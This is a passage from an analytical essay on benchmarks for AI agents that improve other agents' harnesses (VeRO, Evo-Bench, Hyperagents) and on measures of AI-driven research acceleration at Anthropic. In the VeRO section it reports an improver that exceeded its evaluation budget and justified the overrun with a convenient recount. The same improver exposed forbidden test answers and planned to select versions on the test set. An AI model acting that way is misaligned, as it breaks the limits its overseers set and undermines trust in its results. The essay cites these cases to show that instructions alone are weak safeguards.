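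For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 worked in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, with six days, $3,000 of model use and separate GPU credits. The engineering went well. The agents surveyed the literature, debugged rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and the only problem they couldn't solve was a bug in OpenClaw. But the original authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

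The graders thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable. But the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, dropped them within hours and wrote up the failures as findings. Across fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues then repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent found a real-world dataset and spent the whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, but otherwise it failed in much the same way.

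Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own methods. Some of the core researchers disclose that they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. A slight bias in the graders probably doesn't explain scores this low, though other questions might have given a different result.

A side experiment in the same work is closer to harness improvement. Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 the logs from some pilot runs and asked it to edit the harness so that the failures would not recur. It overgeneralized from a single run, made sweeping changes and swapped rules around without addressing the main problems. This was real harness work that the researchers needed done, and it had little success. But it was one attempt by one model, and Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities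 in frontier AI research. Kirgis and colleagues also raised the task agent's reasoning effort after the pilots, so comparing the pilots with the final runs can't isolate the effect of the edits.

Anthropic's figures on its own staff's work look much more favourable. In September 2026 the company introduced its R&D Automation Index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI at AL3 does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the measured work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above,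 and none had reached AL5.

Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 model-development tasks sampled from its July records, including Slack messages, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It sorted the tasks into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

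The choice of rater is an obvious weakness, because Claude models may all overrate Claude's contributions. If that bias stayed constant, the trend would still be informative. But if Anthropic used a newer model as rater for each edition, the index could rise without any change in the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work and plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures. An easy check would be to have people rate a few hundred of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

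The index and the two rejected papers are quite compatible. A large share of model development is engineering, which the agents in the shadow evaluations handled well, and a person still supervises the work that Claude leads. Nor does a share of tasks translate directly into speed. In their essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the researchers behind the shadow evaluations, bring up Amdahl's law. If a fraction $p$ of the working time becomes $s$ times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

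$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

With $p = 0.26$ and $s = 100$, the factor is only about 1.35. The true factor could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work.

METR spent about eleven weeks examining the speed-up from inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that these benchmarks cover easily verified tasks and may overstate the real improvement. Outsiders can't easily check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment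 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The estimate measures speed, so it can't be used to confirm that Claude led 26% of the work.

None of this directly validates a harness benchmark, which would require testing whether improvers with higher lifts also do better harness work on the job. Kirgis and colleagues tested very few models, had no lifts to compare with their results, and graded research papers, which require much besides a good harness. Anthropic's index covers one company's models and records who did the work rather than how good it was. Its rise since February could come from better models, better harnesses, or staff who had learned to delegate more.

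A direct study might take eight improvers with known lifts and give each a copy of the harness from an agent that a company uses daily. After a month of edits, the company would divide incoming jobs among the eight copies at random and count how many results its staff accept without rework. If the benchmark is valid, staff should accept more results from the copies edited by the high-lift improvers.

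Staff acceptance is not a perfect standard either. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a psychiatrist's rating of a patient may be no more valid than the test it is supposed to check. They compare this to the thermometer, which people first took seriously because it roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold, and later trusted more than that sense. If the benchmark and the staff disagreed about which harness was best, the researchers couldn't assume that the staff were right. They would have to examine the jobs themselves, for example to see whether reviewers had accepted patches that broke something a week later.

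## How a harness-improvement test is run

To test whether an agent can improve a harness, a researcher gives that agent (the improver) the code of a task agent and a limited number of chances to run it, then scores the version the improver returns. Researchers at Scale AI built a system for such tests, called VeRO (Versioning, Rewards, and Observations), and presented it at ICML in July 2026 (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026, *VeRO*). VeRO is the software that surrounds the improver, and VeRO-Bench is the accompanying set of task agents, tasks and scoring procedures. VeRO is a good example because the researchers ran a fairly large study with it and also tried a run without its controls.

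### The objective and the budget

Ursekar and colleagues treat the task agent as a program and ask the improver to search for a better one. The problem can be written as

$$\max_{A\in\mathcal{A}_r}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{E}(A,x)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad n_{\mathcal{E}}\le B.$$

Here $A$ is a task agent, model and harness together, and $\mathcal{A}_r$ is the set of agents that the improver may produce. The improver has to keep the same model, for instance, and may not use test data. $\mathcal{E}(A,x)$ is the evaluator's score for $A$'s attempt at $x$, a task from the test distribution. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over tasks and over chance variation in the agent and the evaluator. The improver makes $n_{\mathcal{E}}$ evaluation calls during its search and may make at most $B$.

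The improver can't calculate this expectation because it sees scores on only a limited number of search tasks. It has to guess which edits will also help on tasks it never sees.

VeRO's budget $B$ counts evaluation calls because they are the expensive part. In one experiment with 89 command-line tasks, the improver's own model use cost about $3, while running the task agent once on every task cost about $180. But the budget doesn't include the computation the improver uses between calls, which can differ greatly between two improvers with the same $B$. Giving them the same $B$ therefore only partly matches their budgets.

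### One cycle of improvement

VeRO's instructions suggest a cycle for the improver to follow but don't require it. In the 89-task experiment on Terminal-Bench 2, the task agent was Claude Haiku 4.5 in Terminus-KIRA, an open-source harness, and it had solved 27 tasks. The improver was Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The improver began by inspecting the traces, the step-by-step records of the failed attempts. Eleven attempts had ended in the same crash, because Haiku sometimes wrote a tool call as plain text where the harness's code expected a structured record. The improver hypothesized that checking for the wrong format would let these attempts continue, so it added the check in five places. It also halved the amount of command output that the model could see at once and added five lines about efficiency to the system prompt. VeRO committed the edit, saving a snapshot of the code with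 its own identifier. To evaluate a version, VeRO loads its snapshot into an isolated environment, runs the task agent, stores the scores and traces, and deducts the run from the budget. The improver can then keep the version or roll back to an earlier one.

The final version solved 30 tasks. The crash was gone, but only three of the 11 affected tasks passed, and the rest failed in some other way. Overall, ten tasks went from failure to success and seven from success to failure. If the edits made no difference on balance, a split at least this uneven would occur about 63% of the time. Another run, with twice the budget, did not fix the crash but solved 33 tasks, apparently because it shortened the prompt and the tool descriptions.

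Since the improver made its three edits together, it's hard to tell which of them caused the loss of the seven tasks. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes an improver that identified this problem in its own work. Two of its candidates combined code repairs with a prompt rewrite, and both scored worse than before. It hypothesized that the rewrite had caused the drop, tested the repairs without it, and eventually switched to a safer change that only added to the harness, which became the best version of the run.

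Both experiments used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final score. Lee and colleagues defend this by arguing that the benchmark is too small and expensive to divide. Even so, the scores can support only the weakest claim in the Magpie example, that the agent improved on the tasks used to improve it.

### Six requirements and the errors they prevent

VeRO sets six requirements for a test of this kind. One is versioning, so it saves every edit as a snapshot in Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code. Without snapshots, if an improver reached 60% with its fourth version and then made three bad edits that it couldn't undo, the tester would conclude that it had found no improvement.

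Enforcing the evaluation budget stops a tester from mistaking extra attempts for skill. In VeRO, the tool that runs evaluations refuses further calls once the budget is used up. Scale's researchers also tried a run where only the written instructions set the limits. They asked Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 to improve an agent on GPQA, using at most eight evaluations on the search set. Claude Code completed ten, counted nine as distinct, and reasoned that this was within the limit if a repeated version counted as "shared".

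Permission control keeps the improver away from the test set and the scoring code. Without it, a tester could mistake copied answers for a better harness. In the same unrestricted run, the improver printed a test question and its answer while checking the dataset's structure, even though its instructions forbade this. GPT-5.4, acting as judge, flagged four messages for exposing test data and six for exceeding the budget. It didn't flag the improver's plan, after one version had scored 62% on the test set, to score another version there to see if it did better. This turns the test set into a selection set, but the judge's rules permitted it because they allowed overall scores from any set of tasks. A single run can't show how common such behaviour is, but it shows that instructions alone are a weak safeguard.

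Reproducible execution means each version runs in an isolated environment built from its own snapshot. This prevents a score from rising just because an earlier version left a useful file behind or someone updated a software package between runs. VeRO achieves this only partly, since some of its task agents use live web search and Wikipedia, where results change over time.

Structured tracing records the score, the errors and every step of each attempt. In one Terminal-Bench run, the task agent solved 27 tasks before the improver's edits and 27 after, but the traces show that attempts ending in a crash or timeout fell from 41 to 27. The harness had become more reliable, but the score stayed the same because most of the tasks that no longer crashed or timed out still failed, and six newly solved tasks were offset by six newly failed ones.

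VeRO also requires a standard observation interface, which gives every improver the same tools for looking at scores, traces and tasks. If one improver could read full traces and another saw only totals, the tester might credit the first with better judgement when it only had more information.

### Eight improvers on five tasks

The main study used five existing benchmarks. GAIA tasks require multi-step research with tools, and TAU-Bench Retail simulates customer service for a shop. SimpleQA contains short factual questions, of which the researchers kept only those that three stronger models all got wrong when asked directly. GPQA and MATH (a set of competition mathematics problems) depend mostly on reasoning. The task agent always ran on GPT-4.1 mini. Each improver had eight evaluation calls, enough for about 400 to 800 task attempts, and the researchers repeated every search three times.

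Seven of the eight improver configurations are coding agents. Two use Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, one unmodified and one with VeRO's tools for running evaluations and reading traces. The other five use a small coding agent that Scale's researchers wrote. Its default form runs on Sonnet 4.5 and can edit any part of the task agent. A restricted form, also on Sonnet, can change only prompts, tool descriptions and parameters. In a third form, a lead agent delegates the editing to helper agents, and the study ran this form separately with Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex. The eighth configuration is GEPA, an existing method for optimizing prompts, which can change the same parts as the restricted form.

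Ursekar and colleagues count 105 runs, as does Siegel (2026) in *Agents Can Now Improve Other Agents*, a post on Scale's blog, but the full results contain 120. The 105 runs come from seven coding-agent configurations, each run three times on each of five tasks. The other 15 come from GEPA.

The table gives the seed harness's score in per cent and the lifts in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Search / selection / test tasks | Seed score | Mean lift, all eight configurations | Best configuration, mean of three runs | Best single run |
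|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 50 / 87 / none | 7 | 9 | 19 | 23 |
| TAU-Bench Retail | 100 / 20 / 115 | 38 | 7 | 17 | 34 |
| SimpleQA | 46 / 45 / 80 | 61 | 7 | 13 | 25 |
| GPQA | 98 / none / 100 | 60 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| MATH | 59 / 60 / 486 | 87 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The best configurations raised scores on the three tool-use benchmarks by considerably more than the average of 8 to 9 points that Ursekar and colleagues report for them. That figure is closer to the average over all configurations.

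The GAIA figures are the least reliable. GAIA had no separate test set, so the researchers used the same 87 tasks to choose the best version and to calculate its final score. In a later experiment on budgets, they ran the default improver again with eight evaluations and rescored the version it chose. That version averaged 19.5%, compared with 26% in the main study. Some of the original gain probably came from luck in choosing the version.

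The budget experiment also suggests that more evaluations wouldn't have raised scores on the reasoning tasks. GPQA stayed between 60% and 63% and MATH at about 89%, whether the improver had two evaluations or 32. GAIA levelled off after eight evaluations and had dropped to 17% by 32. Only Retail kept rising, from 41.2% to 52.8%. Ursekar and colleagues conclude that coding agents can add and refine tools but can't yet improve the model's internal reasoning. On MATH, there was also little room to improve on 87%.

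Repeated runs of the same improver often produced very different scores. On Retail, the delegating improver with Sonnet averaged 51% over three runs, with a best run of 72%, so the other two averaged about 40%, barely more than the seed's 38%. On GAIA, plain Claude Code averaged 13% with a best run of 29%, so its other two runs averaged about 5%, slightly worse than the seed. These results suggest, from only three runs each, that a single run of either improver has about a one in three chance of producing a large gain.

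Ursekar and colleagues also argue that infrastructure matters more than the improver's model. The evidence is mixed. The average score over the five tasks is 50% with the seed harness, 53% after improvement by plain Claude Code, 55% with Claude Code and VeRO's tools, and 61% with Scale's own coding agent in its default form, all with Sonnet 4.5. But the last step both replaces the coding agent and adds tools. Changing only the model in the delegating improver raises the average from 52% with GPT-5.2-Codex to 59% with Opus, a difference of about the same size.

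All these models are now old. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 mini in April 2025, and the improvers' models date from the last months of that year. The study is therefore a better guide to running such a test than to what current improvers can do. *Evo-Bench* tests newer improvers, but its tasks and task agents differ, so comparing lifts between the two studies wouldn't show how much improvers have progressed.

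### Prompt edits and transfer to other models

Scale's researchers had GPT-4.1 label each set of edits the improvers made between consecutive evaluations. After the first round, more than half of these sets included a change to a prompt, in every configuration and on every task. The edits also became less varied, perhaps because improvers went back to changing prompts when more ambitious edits had failed.

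A harness that helps GPT-4.1 mini may not help another model, so the researchers also ran the best versions with other models. Across 22 combinations of task, improver and new model, the score rose in 12, fell in nine and stayed the same in one. Six of the nine falls came from harnesses by GPT-5.2-Codex that had hardly helped GPT-4.1 mini. Sonnet's Retail harness added 24 points with GPT-4.1 and 22 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its GAIA harness added 7 points with GPT-4.1 and 8 with Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, but lowered the score by about 6 with Gemini Flash.

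Siegel writes that structural changes, such as new tools and workflows, still helped when used with other models, while prompt edits had mixed results and sometimes made the agent perform worse than the seed. This is plausible, because wording that corrects one model's usual mistakes may cause mistakes in another. But the published results are broken down by task and model, not by type of edit, and a single harness often contains several types. Confirming the claim would require testing the prompt edits and the tool edits separately on a new model.

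### Improving another agent and improving oneself

In VeRO, the improver works on a separate agent. *AIE-Bench* calls this meta-improvement and covers both it and self-improvement. It calls the improver the meta-agent and the task agent the target-agent. Its tasks come from terminal work and tool calling.

Tests where several improvers work on the same task agent need separate scores from tests where each improver works on itself. With a shared task agent, all the improvers start from the same point, so differences in lift reflect their work and luck. When each one improves itself, the starting points differ too. An agent that goes from 40% to 52% has a larger lift than one that goes from 80% to 84%, but it also had more room to improve and perhaps more obvious faults to repair.

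*RSI-Env* (2026) deals with this by fixing the starting agent, Qwen3.8-27B in a minimal harness. Either this agent improves itself or one of two outside "Teachers" improves it, so any difference in the results comes from the improver. *RSI-Env* also varies how specific a goal the improver gets, from general improvement to a named ability such as reasoning to a particular benchmark. When the agent improved itself with only the general goal, it gained 8.0 points on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, and 3.3 on AIME 2026, a mathematics contest where 3.3 points is one problem out of 30. It lost 3.4 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 4.8 on SimpleQA. An improver that knew the benchmark in advance could have concentrated on it, so its score would have been weaker evidence of whether it can decide for itself what needs work.

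### Choices that change what the test measures

The information an improver receives determines how much the test depends on diagnosing failures. Lee and colleagues gave the same improver, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, different records of its earlier attempts at a text-classification harness. With only the earlier code and scores, its median candidate reached 34.6% accuracy and its best 41.3%. With model-written summaries added, the median was 34.9% and the best 38.7%. With full traces, the median was 50.0% and the best 56.7%. These scores come from the search set, so the best candidates probably look better than they are, but the medians show the same gap. An improver that sees only scores must work largely by trial and error, whereas traces let it find out why an attempt failed. Lu and colleagues let the improver submit its agent to an evaluation service during development and get immediate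 feedback.

Limits on what the improver can edit also affect the results. In VeRO, the restricted improver and GEPA both averaged 54%, seven points below the default improver, which could also rewrite the tools and control code. A test that allowed only such restricted edits would mostly measure how well the improver writes instructions. The gap varies by task. GEPA reached 21% on GAIA, not far below the default improver's 26%, but gained nothing on Retail.

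The measured gain also depends partly on the starting harness and on how well the improver's instructions suit it. Scale's researchers compared an agent called Pawn, which has four tools and a 25-line prompt, with one called Knight, which has six tools and a 140-line prompt. In 16 runs on each, the largest gain on GAIA was 11.5 points for Pawn and 6.9 for Knight. Pawn did best when the improver received a library of design patterns and a set procedure, while Knight did best when the improver received a much shorter brief. With the short brief, Pawn's average on FACTS, a set of search questions, fell slightly below its starting score. In one run with the detailed instructions, the improver gave Pawn a verification tool that raised its GAIA score by nearly 6 points but cut its SimpleQA score by nearly 18.

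VeRO also keeps the improver's own harness fixed. *Hyperagents* compared a fixed improver with one that could rewrite itself, in five runs of 100 rounds each. One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper. The self-rewriting system reached a median test score of 0.710, and the system with the fixed improver scored 0.0. The zero exaggerates the gap, because the seed agent failed this task only by answering in the wrong format, and part of the difference is whether the improver ever fixed the format. Another task was to design reward functions, which define success for a robot in training. The scores there were 0.372 and 0.213, respectively.

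To test whether the improver itself has become better, *Hyperagents* uses a measure called improvement@k. An improver $M$ makes up to $k$ new versions, starting from a task agent $A$. If $A_k^{*}$ is the version with the best validation score and $J$ is the score on the test set, then

$$\text{imp@}k(M,A) = J(A_k^{*}) - J(A).$$

$M$ stays fixed throughout, so this is the quantity $G$ from the Magpie example with the effort capped at $k$ versions. On a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, the original improver had a median imp@50 of 0.0. Improvers that had earlier rewritten themselves while working on papers and robots made large gains, and nearly all the benefit came from the improver rather than from the task agent transferred with it. The seed agent again scored zero because of its output format, so the result is good evidence that the revised improvers could get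 a broken agent working in an unfamiliar field, but weaker evidence that they could refine a working one.

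## Choosing tasks that respond to the harness

A task helps compare harnesses only if some of them do better on it than others. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), agents build harnesses, and three models then run each harness on five tasks. One task is to change vLLM, a program that serves language models. Ten agent-built harnesses produced only one success on it in 30 runs, so the task can't rank the nine that scored zero. A task that every harness solves can't rank them either.

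Tasks whose results never change shrink the measured lift because they still count in the average. If 60 of 100 tasks are impossible for the model, a ten-point gain on the other 40 raises the overall score by only four points. Tasks that the agent solves half the time with any harness are worse, because they also add random variation.

Success on ordinary coding tasks seems to depend very little on which established harness is used. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compares several such harnesses on 642 tasks. The task accounted for 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. The harness did affect token use, which success rates don't measure. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in a harness called Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent. However, people had already debugged these harnesses, and a crude seed harness might have made a bigger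 difference to the scores.

### Difficulty, variance and sensitivity

Hard tasks leave room for improvement. *TransHarness* (2026) selects 100 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, partly by difficulty and partly to cover all eleven of its code repositories. In public records, models solved these tasks 7.2% of the time on average, and 78 of the 100 had no recorded solution. Choosing such hard tasks is reasonable for a search set, where the improver can learn from the traces of failed runs. It would be risky for a test set, because a task that no model has solved may be out of reach with any harness.

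Another option is to pick the tasks whose scores vary most between harnesses, though a harness can do well on a task for reasons that have little to do with its general quality. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 30,000 runs from nine agent benchmarks and found that changing the harness can change which tasks a model solves without improving its overall score. A task's scores may therefore vary widely even if no harness is better overall.

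*Evo-Bench*, published in August 2026, uses a correlation instead. Let $m_h(x)$ be the score on task $x$ with harness $h$, and let $Q_h^{(-x)}$ be that harness's average score on all the other tasks. Over a set of harnesses $\mathcal{H}$, the sensitivity of the task is

$$\mathrm{Sens}(x) = \mathrm{corr}\Big(\{m_h(x)\}_{h\in\mathcal{H}},\ \{Q_h^{(-x)}\}_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\Big).$$

The average leaves out $x$ so that the task doesn't correlate with itself. Sensitivity is high when the harnesses that succeed on the task also do well on other tasks.

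Take four harnesses that average 30, 40, 50 and 60 on the other tasks.

| | Harness A | Harness B | Harness C | Harness D | Variance | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average on other tasks | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | | |
| Task 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Task 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Task 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.77 |

The averages differ from their mean of 45 by −15, −5, 5 and 15. For Task 1, the correlation is $(5+15)/\sqrt{500 \times 1} = 0.89$. For Task 2, the numerator is $-15+15 = 0$, because the worst and best harnesses both solve it. A filter based on variance would rate the two tasks equally.

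Designers of school and psychological tests have long used this statistic, which they call the item-total correlation. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) lists some of its weaknesses. Its maximum falls as a task's success rate moves away from 50%, so hard tasks look less sensitive than moderately hard ones. Task 3's correlation, for example, can't exceed 0.77 even though only the best harness solves it. A low value can also mean that the task measures a different ability from the rest, which isn't a fault.

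### From 73 harnesses to 608 tasks

*Evo-Bench* calculates sensitivities using a varied set of harnesses. To produce these harnesses, it used 320 auxiliary tasks from other sources, mostly ones with low scores and long runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2 each improved the same seed harness on these tasks, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the task agent's model. The four searches produced 73 scored versions, 65 of them distinct. *Evo-Bench* kept three versions from each improver, chosen to cover different designs and including the final version.

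The designers then ran these 12 harnesses on 2,329 candidate tasks from five benchmarks. For search, they used BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, and HLE, a set of expert-level academic questions. APEX-Agents and GDPval supplied office work, and Claw-Eval supplied general agent tasks. The designers removed 397 tasks with zero or negative sensitivity. They grouped the rest by difficulty, defined as one minus the average score of the 12 harnesses, and took the most sensitive tasks from each group. Grouping largely solves the problem with Task 3 because it compares hard tasks only with other hard tasks. Some groups had too few tasks, so the designers restored eight Claw-Eval tasks with slightly negative sensitivity.

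A random split within each group gave 160 visible tasks and 448 held-out ones. The visible tasks serve as both the search set and the selection set, and the held-out tasks are the test set.

Twelve harnesses are few for estimating a correlation. Even if harness quality had no effect on a task, the task's measured sensitivity would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.3, and would be positive about half the time. The filter removed only 6% of the BrowseComp tasks and 8% of the HLE tasks, so most search tasks probably respond to harness quality. It removed 32% of the tasks in APEX-Agents, 38% in Claw-Eval and 44% in GDPval. The GDPval figure is close to what chance alone would produce, so a fair number of its selected tasks may have passed by luck.

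The definition of quality may be part of the reason. BrowseComp and HLE supply 66% of the candidate tasks, so if every task counts equally in $Q_h^{(-x)}$, an office task passes the filter when its results agree with a ranking of harnesses based mainly on search. A task that rewards careful handling of spreadsheets, but not good web search, could fail. Recalculating the sensitivity of each office task against the other office tasks would show how many the filter wrongly removed, without any new runs.

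### What nine improvers achieved

The seed harness is a short loop with two tools, one for running shell commands and one for submitting the answer. Each improver may have the task agent attempt the visible tasks up to 20 times, within 1,000 steps and 48 hours. The improver works in its own fixed harness, which has tools for comparing runs and recording experiments. In the overall score, search and office work each count for 40% and general tasks for 20%.

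| Harness written by | Search | Office | General | Overall | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 | 16.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 | 16.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.4 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 43.5 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 36.3 | 37.8 | 59.4 | 41.5 | 11.8 |
| MiniMax M3 | 33.6 | 41.7 | 56.3 | 41.4 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27b | 34.8 | 38.8 | 50.0 | 39.4 | 9.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34.4 | 39.1 | 48.4 | 39.1 | 9.4 |
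| Kimi K2.7 Code | 34.5 | 38.1 | 48.4 | 38.7 | 9.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 24.2 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 35.9 | 6.2 |
| Seed harness | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 | |
| Human-built composite | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 | 17.8 |

Most of the gain comes from search, which contributes 13.1 of the 16.6 points GPT-5.6 Sol gained and nearly all of GLM-5.2's 13.8. The seed had no web search tool, so an improver could gain a lot by building one. GPT-5.6 Sol built tools to search the web, fetch pages, and strip out scripts and styling while keeping links. A large part of the overall score therefore measures how well a model supplies one obviously missing tool.

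The human-built harness gained only 5.5 points on office tasks, compared with 35.0 on search, so the improvers' small office gains don't necessarily mean they are bad at office work. Either office tasks leave less for any harness to improve, or people haven't found the right harness yet. On general tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.7-Max beat the human-built harness by 3.1 points, which is two tasks out of 64 and could easily be luck.

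The human-built composite also has an advantage because it uses a specialised harness for each kind of task: MiroFlow for search, Stirrup for office work and Claw-Eval's own for general tasks. An improver has to submit a single harness for all three. GPT-5.6 Sol handled this by writing a router that recognises the kind of task and loads separate prompts and tools. Its office prompts tell the agent to note the file, page and spreadsheet cell that each piece of evidence came from, and its general prompts include a guard against sending an email that the user only wanted drafted.

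Several improvers found their best version early and then made it worse. DeepSeek V4 Pro got its best score on the visible tasks, 46.5, in its third round. It treated the result as an outlier and submitted a version that scored 42.6, with five rounds unused. Qwen3.6-27b reached 49.7 in round ten, later added a faulty checker that crashed 159 of the 160 tasks, and submitted a repaired version that scored 45.4. Kimi K2.7 Code tried seven more changes after its best round without improving its score, then went back to the earlier version. The final score therefore depends partly on whether the model keeps its best version, which a few lines of control code could do automatically.

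Going back to the highest-scoring version isn't always right either. Three rounds of Qwen3.6-27b ran identical code, but their scores differed by up to 2.2 points. Kimi's chosen version scored 45.9 on the visible tasks and 38.7 on the held-out ones. As with Magpie, the drop probably reflects both overfitting and the choice of a version whose visible score was lucky. Rerunning the best two or three versions before choosing would reduce the effect of luck.

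Extra time can still help after early saturation. When the designers raised the budget from 10 rounds to 15 and then 20, the held-out scores of both GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max rose each time. With only two models and one search at each budget, these results suggest a trend but don't establish it.

GPT-5.6 Sol's search cost more than $500, while GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max each cost less than $40 and DeepSeek V4 Pro less than a dollar. These figures cover the improver's model use but not the task agent or the grader. GLM-5.2 achieved 83% of the top lift for less than a tenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's improver cost, a trade-off many companies would probably prefer.

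### When the task agent runs on another model

The designers repeated the test with two other task models and two improvers. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a weaker model, the overall score rose from 13.9 to 27.9 when Qwen3.7-Max wrote the harness and to 29.2 when GLM-5.2 did. With GLM-5.2 as the task model, the score rose from 38.0 to 42.7 with a harness by Qwen3.7-Max and to 48.4 with one by GLM-5.2.

Qwen3.7-Max's harness raised the overall score to 42.7 but cut the General score from 73.4 to 46.9, or from 47 solved tasks out of 64 to 30. That drop is too large to put down to chance. The overall score still went up because the search score rose by 20.3 points and has twice the weight. The improver can see scores for each kind of task, but it is instructed to maximize the overall score, so accepting the loss would have been consistent with its instructions. A benchmark could discourage such trades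 by rejecting any harness that loses more than a few points in one area.

These results show that the same improvers can help different task agents. *Evo-Bench* presents them as evidence that the evolved harnesses transfer between models, but each improver started a new search for each task model. A transfer test would run one finished harness with a new model. In such a test in *HarnessCompass*, a harness developed with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on held-out tasks from 70.2% to 73.6% without further changes.

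The sensitivities probably also depend on the task model. All 12 harnesses ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a task that responds to the harness with that model may be too hard for a weaker model, or too easy for a stronger one, for the harness to matter. Lin and colleagues found that models of middling strength benefit most from a revised harness. The designers could test whether the sensitivities depend on the model by rerunning the 12 harnesses with GLM-5.2 on a few hundred of the tasks and checking whether the same tasks are sensitive.

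### One search per improver

Each improver had a single search, so the ranking may partly reflect luck. Scale's study with VeRO found large differences between repeated searches by the same improver. But *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) found small differences in average score when GPT-5.6 Sol improved its own harness three times from the same start. The averages over five benchmarks were 60.7, 61.0 and 60.2, with a standard deviation of 0.38, although scores on single benchmarks varied by about three to five points.

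Three runs give a very loose estimate of a standard deviation, and the true value in Xu's set-up could be as high as 2.4. Two single searches would then typically differ by three or four points by chance. That is more than the 2.3-point gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, which would be real only if every search in *Evo-Bench* were as stable as Xu's three runs suggest. Gemma-4-31B would still be clearly behind GPT-5.6 Sol, but the order of most neighbouring models in the table would be meaningless. The apparent range of lifts, from 6.2 to 16.6, includes this chance variation, which matters for the wider disagreement about whether the choice of improver makes much difference.

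Running five searches per model would give a usable estimate of the spread. Even with a standard deviation of 0.38, confirming GPT-5.6 Sol's half-point lead over Claude Opus 4.8 would take about ten searches per model and cost more than $5,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol alone.

### Models that helped to choose the tasks

Three of the four models that wrote the 12 selection harnesses were also in the main test, where they took the top three places. If the ranking were random, this would happen one time in 84. The selection could have helped them, but they are also strong models and might have led on any set of tasks.

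The 12 harnesses determine what counts as quality. Suppose all four models tend to build a web-page cleaner, and the versions with the best cleaner score highest. Tasks that reward a good cleaner then get high sensitivities and enter the benchmark. Another model might build a good memory for past searches. If none of the 12 harnesses has one, the filter cannot detect the tasks where it would help, and that model gets less credit for its work.

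In a study of an earlier generation of language benchmarks, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 models in turn to filter easy questions out of four datasets. The models' ranking depended on which one did the filtering, and the remaining questions were especially hard for models built on the same base as the filtering model. Filtering hurt the model used as the filter because it removed questions that model found easy. A filter that keeps tasks on which a model's better harnesses succeed would more likely favour that model.

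The designers could test for this by repeating the selection without the three harnesses that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote, then doing the same for Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2. They would run the finished harnesses from the main test on each new set of held-out tasks. If a model's lead shrank mainly when its own harnesses were left out of the selection, the original ranking was biased. A better check would use selection harnesses written by people and by models outside the ranking. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that benchmark developers should routinely publish the result of every item. With the 12 scores for each of the 2,329 tasks, outsiders could redo the selection and see how much it changes.

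### Selected tasks and ordinary work

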